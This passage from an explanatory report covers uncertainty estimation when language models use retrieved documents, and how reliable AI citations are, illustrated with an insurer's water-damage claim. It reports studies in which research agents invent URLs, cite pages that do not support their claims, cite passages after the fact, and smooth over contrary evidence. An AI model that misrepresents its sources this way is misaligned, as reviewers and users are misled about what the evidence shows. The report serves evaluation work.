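Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring the error rate among high-agreement answers on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field. For the insurer, that means comparing the model's answer with the handler's final decision on settled claims where all the runs agreed. With 300 such claims and an error rate near 6%, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

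## What happens to uncertainty estimates when the model is given retrieved documents?

Most of the experiments so far tested models on what they had learned in training. An insurer could not rely on that knowledge for the ceiling claim, because the answer depends on the wording of one policy and the notes in one file. It would use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Good documents can raise accuracy a great deal, but they also change what agreement between samples measures, because every sample is based on the same documents.

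### The pipeline and its faults

Before any question arrives, the program splits the documents into passages and builds an index of them. For each question it then takes four steps:

1. It writes a search query, which is often just the question itself.
2. It scores the passages against the query. BM25, a long-established method, looks for shared words. Newer retrievers such as Contriever turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their content, and compare the lists.
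3. It puts the best passages into the prompt, usually somewhere between three and ten.
4. The model reads the prompt and answers.

Each step can go wrong. The amendment that changed the water-damage clause may be missing from the index, or the query may fail to find it. The search may return something irrelevant, such as notes on an older claim at the same address. Two documents may conflict, as when the adjuster reports a burst pipe and the plumber reports months of seepage. The model can also misread the right page, for instance by overlooking an exception at the end of a clause.

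Conflicts between retrieved documents can be hard to notice from the answer. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search on whether pregnant women can drink coffee. One document states that coffee is safe in pregnancy, and another warns that too much can be risky. If the model attends mainly to the first, its answer is confident but incomplete.

### Why shared documents make samples agree

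Suppose the index holds both the current policy and an outdated version. The wording of the program's query varies between runs, so the search returns the current version 70% of the time and the outdated one 30%. The model answers "covered" in 95% of runs when the prompt contains the current version, and "excluded" in 95% of runs when it contains the outdated one.

If the insurer searches once and then draws ten samples, it should expect 95% of them to give the favoured answer, whichever version the search found. If it repeats the search with a new query for every sample, it should expect only 68% to answer "covered" ($0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05$), because the samples now also reflect the uncertainty about which document applies.

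The entropy formula from the first section expresses this exactly if documents $d$ take the place of the model's parameters. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$,

$$H(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_d\big[H(a \mid x, d)\big] + I(a; d \mid x)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, 0.63 nats in the example. The first term on the right, 0.20 nats, is the uncertainty that remains once the documents are in the prompt. The second, 0.43 nats, comes from not knowing which documents the search will return. Sampling with one fixed set of documents estimates only the remaining uncertainty for that set, so it misses the second term, which is the larger one in this example.

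A fall in entropy is therefore hard to interpret. In the experiment by Kossen and colleagues, a passage that contained the answer lowered semantic entropy and raised accuracy. But an outdated policy that is worded just as clearly could lower entropy just as much and make the answer wrong.

### Five conditions for a useful score

To work out how a score ought to respond to documents, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, compared a model's answer before and after retrieval. Their main example is the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", with a document that gives the correct answer, Old Trafford. They set five conditions:

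1. The model answers "Old Trafford" both times. The document supports it, so uncertainty should fall.
2. The model answers "Wembley Stadium" both times. The document contradicts it, so uncertainty should rise.
3. The model changes from "Wembley Stadium" to "Old Trafford". Uncertainty should fall.
4. The model changes from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley Stadium". Uncertainty should rise.
5. The document has nothing to do with the question and the answer stays the same. Uncertainty should stay about the same.

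The conditions assume that the documents are correct and do not contradict one another. Under that assumption, the third and fourth follow from the principle that a wrong answer should have higher uncertainty than a right one. The other three rest on intuition. The first is also slightly too strict, because a score already at its minimum cannot fall.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven scores, including semantic entropy and the network measures, on 3,000 questions from each of three sets. They drew ten samples per question from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Mistral. The table shows the soft count of meanings for Llama 2 on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row uses irrelevant documents that the researchers chose, and the others use passages that Contriever retrieved.

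| Answer without and with documents | Soft count without | Soft count with | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 2.03 | 1.14 | Fall |
| Same wrong answer both times | 2.09 | 1.27 | Rise |
| Wrong, then right | 4.73 | 1.11 | Fall |
| Right, then wrong | 2.56 | 1.41 | Rise |
| Unchanged, with an irrelevant document | 2.27 | 2.22 | Stay about the same |

The count fell in all four of the first rows, including the two where it should have risen. None of the seven scores met all five conditions, and they failed the second and fourth most often. The test is somewhat strict for these two conditions, because it treated every wrong answer as contradicted by the documents, when the search may have found nothing useful. When the researchers chose relevant documents, the count still fell in both cases, although the fall for repeated wrong answers was not statistically significant.

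The scores were still somewhat useful after retrieval, because wrong answers had a higher average count (1.27 or 1.41 in the table) than right ones (1.14 or 1.11). But the differences had become small, and nearly every answer would now pass a threshold that the insurer had set without documents.

Irrelevant documents lowered the scores too. Across all PopQA questions, adding an irrelevant document cut Llama 2's soft count from 4.25 to 2.28 without improving accuracy. The last row of the table shows hardly any change when the answer stayed the same, so the drop must come mainly from questions where the document changed the answer. A model that kept replying that the document did not contain the answer would produce this pattern. Mistral's count fell from 4.18 to 1.08, the same as with the right document.

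Both models are old, and a current one may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page.

### Irrelevant documents in the URAG benchmark

URAG, published in March 2026, at first seems to contradict this finding. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight RAG methods on eight sets of questions in fields from medicine to programming, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They converted every task to multiple choice and measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of a single answer. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

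1. On calibration questions with known answers, compute $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct option.
2. Find the value $\hat q$ that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new question, keep every option $c$ for which $1 - p_c \le \hat q$.

If $\hat q$ is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a ceiling claim whose options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the set contains the first two. The set will contain the right answer about 90% of the time, as long as the new questions resemble the calibration questions. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

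In one experiment, the researchers added ten randomly chosen documents to the ten the search returned. The table gives results for the simplest method, which searches once with the original question.

| Task | Measure | No documents | Ten retrieved | Ten retrieved, ten random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a code change | Accuracy | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| | Set size | 4.64 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| Checking claims in a dialogue | Accuracy | 47% | 72% | 47% |
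| | Set size | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.36 |
| Completing a Python function | Accuracy | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| | Set size | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

On the first two tasks, the random documents eliminated the gain in accuracy and made the sets larger, so uncertainty rose. But the 2025 experiment compared irrelevant documents with no documents. The same comparison here, between the first and last columns, shows practically equal accuracy and slightly smaller sets with the documents. The two studies then agree on the direction of the effect, though it is small in URAG and the first task had only 82 test questions.

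Entropy uses only the model's answers, so it can stay low even when accuracy falls sharply. Conformal prediction uses known correct answers, so if bad documents lead the model to give the correct options low probabilities on the calibration questions, $\hat q$ rises and the prediction sets grow. An insurer can get this benefit only by calibrating on settled claims that went through the same search system, and it would need to recalibrate whenever the document collection changed substantially.

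Across the eight methods, higher accuracy generally went with smaller sets (a correlation of −0.76), though there were exceptions. On health claims with three possible verdicts, for example, retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average set still contained 2.65 verdicts.

### Verbalised confidence with misleading passages

A model's stated confidence is also unreliable when it is given retrieved documents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When given passages from an ordinary search, the models had an average expected calibration error of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and retriever.

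To find the cause, they gave two of the models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two more passages. The added passages were both irrelevant, both on topic but insufficient to answer the question, or both contradictory, supporting a wrong answer. Irrelevant and insufficient passages raised the models' average confidence, though they added nothing useful. Contradictory passages barely changed confidence, but calibration error rose by 32% for one model and 35% for the other. The models evidently picked one side of the conflict and stated the same confidence as they would have without it.

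It is not obvious how a conflict should change a model's confidence. Liu and colleagues argue that a model has no way to identify the true passage, so it should answer from its training and state the confidence it would have had without documents. The second of the five conditions assumes that the document is right, so a contradicting document should lower confidence. The insurer's case is closer to the second view, because its own policy wording determines what the policy covers, whatever the model learned about typical household policies. Neither rule helps much when the adjuster and the plumber disagree, and that claim should go to a handler.

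### Thirty-four models on radiology questions

A clinical study from May 2026, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, shows how these effects combine on a larger scale. It tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Within each condition, all of a model's samples had the same material in the prompt. The confidence score was one minus the normalised entropy of the sampled answers. The study defined dangerous overconfidence as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.80 that a radiologist had labelled clinically risky.

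| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report compiled from several searches | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

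The radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the right answers, so no real search could be expected to match the results in the second row. The compiled report came from a separate program that broke each question into parts, searched the reference site Radiopaedia for evidence on each option and wrote up the results. With the report, accuracy was two points higher than with a single search, but dangerous overconfidence went back up to 8.0%, the same as with no documents. Compared with the question alone, dangerous overconfidence became more common in 18 of the 34 models and less common in 14.

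Confidence also separated right answers from high-risk errors less well with the compiled report. It averaged 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors with the question alone, compared with 96.8% and 93.0% with the report. A report in which the evidence has already been weighed may hide disagreements that the raw passages would show, and any mistake in it reaches every sample. The study did not test this explanation.

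In a separate experiment with eight of the models, voting over repeated samples barely helped. When the models were given passages from one search, voting raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.2% and reduced high-risk errors from 7.4% to 6.9%. Asking different models did not reliably help either. In groups of three models, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions without documents and on 6.5% with shared passages.

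The risk labels are partly subjective, since a second radiologist agreed with the high-risk label on only 60% of the options. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between rows, because all rows use the same labels.

### Checking the answer against the documents

Retrieval also supplies something that a model answering from memory lacks, namely a text against which a program can check the answer. Soudani and colleagues used this to correct the scores. They multiplied each uncertainty score $U$ by a factor that depends on the documents:

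$$U' = (k_4 - k_1 E - k_2 R_1 - k_3 R_2)\,U$$

$E$ measures how similar the answers with and without documents are. $R_1$ measures how well the documents support the answer given without them, and $R_2$ measures how well they support the answer given with them. All three run from 0 to 1. For the two versions that check support directly, the best weights were 0.05 for $k_1$ and $k_2$, 0.90 for $k_3$ and 1.20 for $k_4$, so the factor depends mostly on $R_2$. When the answer stays the same, the factor is 0.20 if the documents fully support it and 1.15 if they do not support it at all.

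They measured support in three ways. One used an NLI model to test whether the document entails the answer. Another used MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a source. The third measured influence instead of support, by comparing the probabilities of each token $r_n$ with the document $c$ in the prompt and without it:

$$m_n = \text{KL}\big(P(r_n \mid r_{<n}, q, c)\,\|\,P(r_n \mid r_{<n}, q)\big)$$

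KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $q$ is the question. The table shows the AUROC for semantic entropy with Llama 2 and passages from Contriever.

| Correction | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
| Influence of the document | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.626 |
| Entailment by an NLI model | 0.698 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
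| MiniCheck | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.725 |

Entailment helped a little, and MiniCheck helped much more. Knowing that a document had influenced the answer did not improve semantic entropy, which makes sense because a misleading document also influences the answer. The corrected scores still violated the second condition in most cases, so the gain in AUROC did not depend on meeting all five conditions.

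This kind of check is only as reliable as the documents, because a superseded policy can fully support a wrong decision. Whether the model's own citations point to real support is a separate question.

### Are the documents sufficient?

A correct document may support an answer without being enough to justify it. A page stating that the policy covers escape of water supports the answer "covered", but whether the ceiling claim qualifies also depends on the page of exclusions. A sufficiency check tests whether the documents are enough to answer the question, so it can run before the model has answered.

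Liu and colleagues built such a check into the model's reasoning. They fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges each passage, then the passages as a group, and then answers and states its confidence. Some examples included a contradictory passage, some mixed a good passage with unhelpful ones, and some had no useful passages. Calibration error fell by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. The intermediate judgements may be as useful to the insurer as the confidence figure, because a claims handler who reads "no passage states the exclusions" knows what to look for.

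Another test is to remove the documents and ask again. If the model gives the same answer without the policy, it may be relying on what household policies usually say. If the answer changes, the documents caused the change, which may be a correction or a new error. When Nguyen and colleagues sorted the dialogue claims by whether the model had been right without documents, a single search corrected 59% of the wrong answers and made 13% of the right ones wrong. A changed answer is a reason to read the document, and the entailment check can help decide which changes to review first.

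### Searching again in different ways

The example with two versions of the policy suggests varying the search itself. This is most useful in systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, because an irrelevant document found early on can steer every later query. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, propose a method called R²C that disturbs this process on purpose. The system first answers normally. For each further run, R²C picks one of three changes at random:

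- It rewords one of the search queries.
- It tells the model to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful and to write a new query.
- It summarises all the documents, has the model check its final answer against them, and restarts the search if the answer fails.

The first two apply at a random step, and the system then continues as usual to a new answer. The confidence score is the share of runs that end in the original answer.

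The researchers compared R²C with three other ways of producing the runs, using five systems, three sets of 500 questions and Qwen2.5-7B as the model. Each method drew ten runs per question. The methods differ in how much of the search they repeat:

| What varies between runs | Different documents per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reasoning after the last search | 5.8 | 0.706 |
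| Everything, starting from scratch | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| Everything after a random step | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| Deliberate changes (R²C) | 24.7 | 0.820 |

Scores improved as the runs drew on more documents. This fits the argument that samples sharing the same pages miss much of the uncertainty, but doesn't prove it, because R²C also has the model check its answer. In one exception, for one system on the hardest questions, keeping the documents fixed gave an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.758 for R²C.

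R²C matched the other methods' scores with about three runs instead of ten, and used about 2.5 times fewer tokens. The researchers also used the scores to decide when a system should withhold its answer. A decision counted as right if the system gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. Decisions based on R²C were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 74.3% for ordinary self-consistency. These figures are less impressive because the five systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, so withholding every answer would have been right about 72% of the time.

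The insurer could do a simple version of this by running two searches, "sudden escape of water" and "gradual seepage exclusion", and comparing the answers. This would not help if the index contained only the superseded policy, because every search would lead to the same wrong wording.

### Using uncertainty to decide when to search

Developers also use uncertainty to decide when to retrieve documents. The system starts answering from memory and searches only when a score $u$ passes a threshold $\tau$. This could avoid unnecessary searches and find facts that the original question gave no reason to look for. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods. FLARE searches when the model is about to produce a token with a low probability. DRAGIN combines the entropy of the next token with measures of the model's attention to each word. ETC follows changes in entropy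 from token to token, and SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states.

All of these miss errors that the model makes confidently. In one example, DRAGIN found high uncertainty at "II", which the model had copied from the question, and low uncertainty at a film director's name that the model had got wrong. A self-consistent error would also often fail to trigger the search that could have corrected it.

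Min and colleagues tried using a training corpus, rather than the model's own signals, to decide when to search. Before the model answers, their program counts how often the names in the question occur in the corpus, which has about 4 trillion tokens, and searches if the average count is below 1,000. After each sentence, it checks whether the names the sentence connects ever occur near each other in the corpus. If they don't, the program searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, for three sizes of the open model OLMo 2.

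| When the system searches | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 22.6% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| Once, before answering | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.5% |
| After every sentence | 14.5% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| FLARE | 20.3% | 15.3% | 28.3% |
| DRAGIN | 17.5% | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| ETC | 25.1% | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| SeaKR | 24.8% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| QuCo-RAG | 35.3% | 35.0% | 41.6% |

With one exception, the triggers based on the model's own uncertainty did worse than a single search before answering. Searching after every sentence did worst, so extra documents can hurt here too. The corpus counts worked clearly better. They also improved GPT-5-chat, whose training data is not public, by 8.7 and 5.5 percentage points on two sets of questions.

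Corpus counts work better for public facts than for private records. A policyholder's address and a local plumber's name will almost never occur together in a training corpus, so the program would search after nearly every sentence about the ceiling claim. The insurer already knows that each claim requires the policy and the adjuster's notes, so it can retrieve both every time without first checking the model's uncertainty.

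## Does a citation show that a claim can be trusted?

With the policy and the adjuster's notes in the prompt, the insurer can ask the model to cite a source for each statement it makes about the ceiling claim. A citation makes a statement look reliable, but it can fail in at least five ways:

| Question about the citation | How it could fail on the ceiling claim |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The model cites an engineer's report that nobody wrote |
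| Is it on the topic? | The model cites the policy's section on theft |
| Does it support the statement? | The model cites the adjuster's notes for a burst pipe, but that pipe burst years ago |
| Is the source itself right? | The model cites an outdated version of the policy |
| Did the model use it? | The model answers from general knowledge of household policies, then looks for a clause that fits |

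Researchers call a claim grounded if an identified source supports it. A grounded claim can still be false, because the source can be wrong.

### Invented and irrelevant sources

A program can test whether a web page exists by requesting it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions this way. When a page failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as a dead link if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

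Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in its deep research mode, in which a system runs many searches and writes a long report. Four OpenAI models had no dead links among their failures, so all their failed addresses appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so real pages it never saved may have been counted as invented, which would raise the figures.

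Broken addresses are the easiest citation failure to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* that only 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented, both in conversations donated by users of four chatbots and in tests of newer models.

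Invented references have also become more common in published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found them in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed cases in one computing-education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

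A real source can still have nothing to do with the question. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the real references from the research agent InternAgent-1.5 came from unrelated fields. A link checker would have passed all of these references. The paper presents a competing system, so the result may not be typical.

Citations to nonexistent documents are less of a concern for the insurer than for a company whose model cites the open web. The insurer's model draws on a closed set of files, so a program can confirm that each cited document is in the claim folder.

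### How to compute a support score

Testing whether a source supports a statement takes more work. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, leaving out sentences that need no source.
2. Pair each claim with the sources cited for it.
3. Ask an NLI model or a language model whether those sources entail the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

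If $s_i$ is 1 when the cited sources support claim $i$ and 0 when they do not, the score for an answer with $m$ claims is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, call this share citation recall and describe it as the standard measure of citation quality.

Suppose the model writes a note recommending payment for the ceiling, and the note contains ten claims. Five give names, addresses and amounts, all correctly cited. These are the other five:

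| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy was in force on 3 March | Policy schedule | Yes |
| The policy covers sudden escape of water | Policy, section 2 | Yes |
| The policy excludes gradual seepage | Policy, exclusions | Yes |
| The ceiling collapsed on 3 March | Adjuster's notes | Yes |
| The water came from a pipe that burst that day | Adjuster's notes | No, the notes mention a burst pipe only in connection with an earlier claim |

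The support score is 0.9, but the insurer has no evidence that the escape of water was sudden, and the decision depends on that. With only the five claims in the table, the score would have been 0.8. Including the names and amounts raised the score without making the payment any safer.

An average is the wrong summary when a decision needs several claims to be true at once. The insurer could instead list the claims that payment depends on, such as the cause and date of the damage, and require support for each one. The note would then go to a handler despite its score of 0.9.

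The crucial claim may also have no citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer has citations on the word "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months". A score that averages over the existing citations would not reflect the missing one.

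The method of counting matters too. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, record two things for every statement $i$ and every listed source $j$. $C_{ij}$ is 1 if the statement cites the source, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the source supports the statement. From these they compute

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}}$$

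In their illustration, four of the seven citations are correct, which gives a citation accuracy of 57%. Yet five of the six relevant statements (83%) have support from at least one listed source. The percentages differ because a statement can cite the wrong source while another listed source supports it. In that case a handler only needs to correct the reference, whereas a claim that no listed source supports is doubtful.

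### How often cited sources support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) report the broadest audit of current systems. They had 14 models search the web and write research reports, then extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. A program tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The table gives results for six of the models.

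| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. The cited pages supported the claims 39% to 77% of the time for the frontier models, and only 24% of the time for one open model. So a reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the page supports the claim.

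Support also fell as the search grew longer. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on the topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine too many. This explanation fits the results of Hirsch and colleagues, who examined three open multi-agent research systems. In two of the systems, the agent that summarised one web page at a time made mistakes in 1% and 15% of its sentences. In the third, the corresponding agent summarised all the results of a query together and made mistakes in 62%. The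 insurer's system reads only a few documents per claim, so it is closer to the top of the table, although Onweller and colleagues did not test private files.

The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 judgements reviewed by hand. For the topic test, it received at most 5,000 characters of each page. The paper does not give a limit for the support test, but if the same limit applied, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page. The program also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Although the paper mentions 130 questions, every success rate it reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

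*DeepTRACE* found a similar range with a different method. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research systems. Across the research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search, citation accuracy ranged from 31% for the web search to 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode. They excluded the roughly 15% of pages that their program could not read, so unreadable pages cannot explain the low scores. However, their judge was also a language model, and its verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62.

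The result for Perplexity's deep research mode looks doubtful, because 58% of its citations were accurate, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

The audits by Rao, Onweller and Narayanan Venkit and their colleagues measure different things, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Together they suggest that citations to real pages that do not support the claim are much more common than citations to invented pages.

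A claim can fail a support test and still be true. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in the reports of Nvidia's AI-Q system to the agents that introduced them. Most came from the main agent, which writes the final report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not support. In the rest, the material supported the statement but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the agent had relied on notes that had no citation. This split is approximate, because their method gave the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences.

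### Claims that go further than the evidence

A supported claim can still mislead if the model leaves out contrary evidence. If the adjuster and the plumber disagree about the cause, a note that cites only the adjuster can pass the support test even though the file as a whole doesn't establish the cause.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested whether the conclusions in agents' reports fairly summarize the documents they cite. For each main conclusion, one program collected passages from the cited documents that supported it, and another searched the same documents for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 meant that it lacked an important qualification.

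On one set of research questions, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

The models seem to have overstated conclusions partly because they had hardly read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which could easily leave out a limitation stated later on the page. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to state conditions and disagreements. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone worked nearly as well. This is a reason for the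 insurer to put the whole policy and all the damage reports into the prompt and to ask explicitly where they conflict.

### Sources that are wrong

A support test does not check whether the source itself is reliable, so that has to be judged separately. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates cited web pages on eight measures, including factual accuracy, freshness and authority. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. An automatic detector flagged about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and an AI-generated page is not necessarily wrong. But if a page repeats another model's error, citing it makes the error look confirmed.

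The insurer can use a program to compare the dates on the cited policy with the date of the damage and reject a version that was not in force, but the program cannot check whether the adjuster identified the right pipe.

### Citations added afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped produce it. A model may instead answer from memory and then cite whatever passage contains similar words. They call this post-rationalisation, and the resulting text looks the same as text with faithful citations.

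They tested for this by copying a few words of the model's answer into another document and asking the question again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

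The citation moved this way for 14% and 15% of claims on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further to search and answer correctly did no better. Wallat and colleagues reported 57% for a larger model when they added words to retrieved documents it had not cited, but they scored the test differently, so the results are hard to compare. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the plot summary does contain the words after the change, so a model told to cite the passages could simply be following its instructions.

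For a single claim, whether the model used the cited clause matters less than whether the clause supports the answer. If section 2 covers the damage, the insurer should pay regardless of how the model found it. But a handler cannot assume from the citation that the model took the clause into account or read the exclusions next to it. The insurer can test whether the model used the clause by rewriting it, in a copy of the file, to exclude burst pipes. If the model still answers "covered" and cites the same clause, its answer does not depend on the clause's wording.

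### Are grounded claims more often true?

Amani and colleagues found that grounded claims were more accurate than ungrounded ones, although the audits make citations look like weak evidence. They split chatbot answers into claims and looked for support first in the cited pages, then in pages the search returned but the answer did not cite. Another model with web access scored each claim's accuracy from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

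| Chatbot | Supported by its own citation | Supported only by an uncited search result | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

On all four platforms, claims without support scored lowest, although the difference for Claude is well within the margin of error. Claims supported only by an uncited source scored nearly as high as those with a supporting citation. The score seems to depend on whether a source supports the claim, whether or not the model cites it.

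This is consistent with the audits, because the second column covers only claims whose citations had passed a support test, and the audits show that many citations would fail one. A citation is therefore some evidence of accuracy once it has been checked, but little before then. In the retrieval experiments by Soudani and colleagues, checking answers against the documents also helped rank right answers above wrong ones.

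The evidence is limited in two ways. The judge itself searched the web, so it may have been more likely to confirm claims that appear on web pages, including false ones. Also, a difference between averages does not show how well support separates individual true claims from false ones. Amani and colleagues report no AUROC, and a gap as small as DeepSeek's 0.25 points would probably help little in ordering a review queue.

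### What a source gives the reviewer

A traceable source is useful even when the support score isn't, because a person can check it. If the model cites a particular paragraph of the adjuster's notes, the handler can read it and see that the burst pipe belongs to an earlier claim, even if the model gets this wrong in every sample.

The handler can do this faster when the citation is precise. A citation to "Adjuster's notes" may mean searching twelve pages, while a quoted sentence with a page number takes seconds to find. Onweller and colleagues mention a citation feature from Anthropic that returns the exact position of the cited text in the source. The insurer could use these positions to show each passage next to the claim that cites it, starting with the claims that payment depends on. Among those, claims that failed a support test or have no citation should come first.

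The handler has to read the passage for its meaning, because matching words are not enough. In the Batman example, someone looking for "Heath Ledger" would have found the name in the wrong document. The adjuster's notes likewise contain the words "burst pipe", and only the date beside them shows that they refer to a different claim.

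## Can checking with tools, as in ReAct, reveal unreliable answers?

A handler can search the file again to find the date that ties the burst pipe to an earlier claim, and so can a model if a program lets it. Two types of tool are useful for such checks. Evidence tools, such as web search, return outside information, while verification tools, such as code interpreters, return the results of computations. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, and its trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results.

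### How ReAct works

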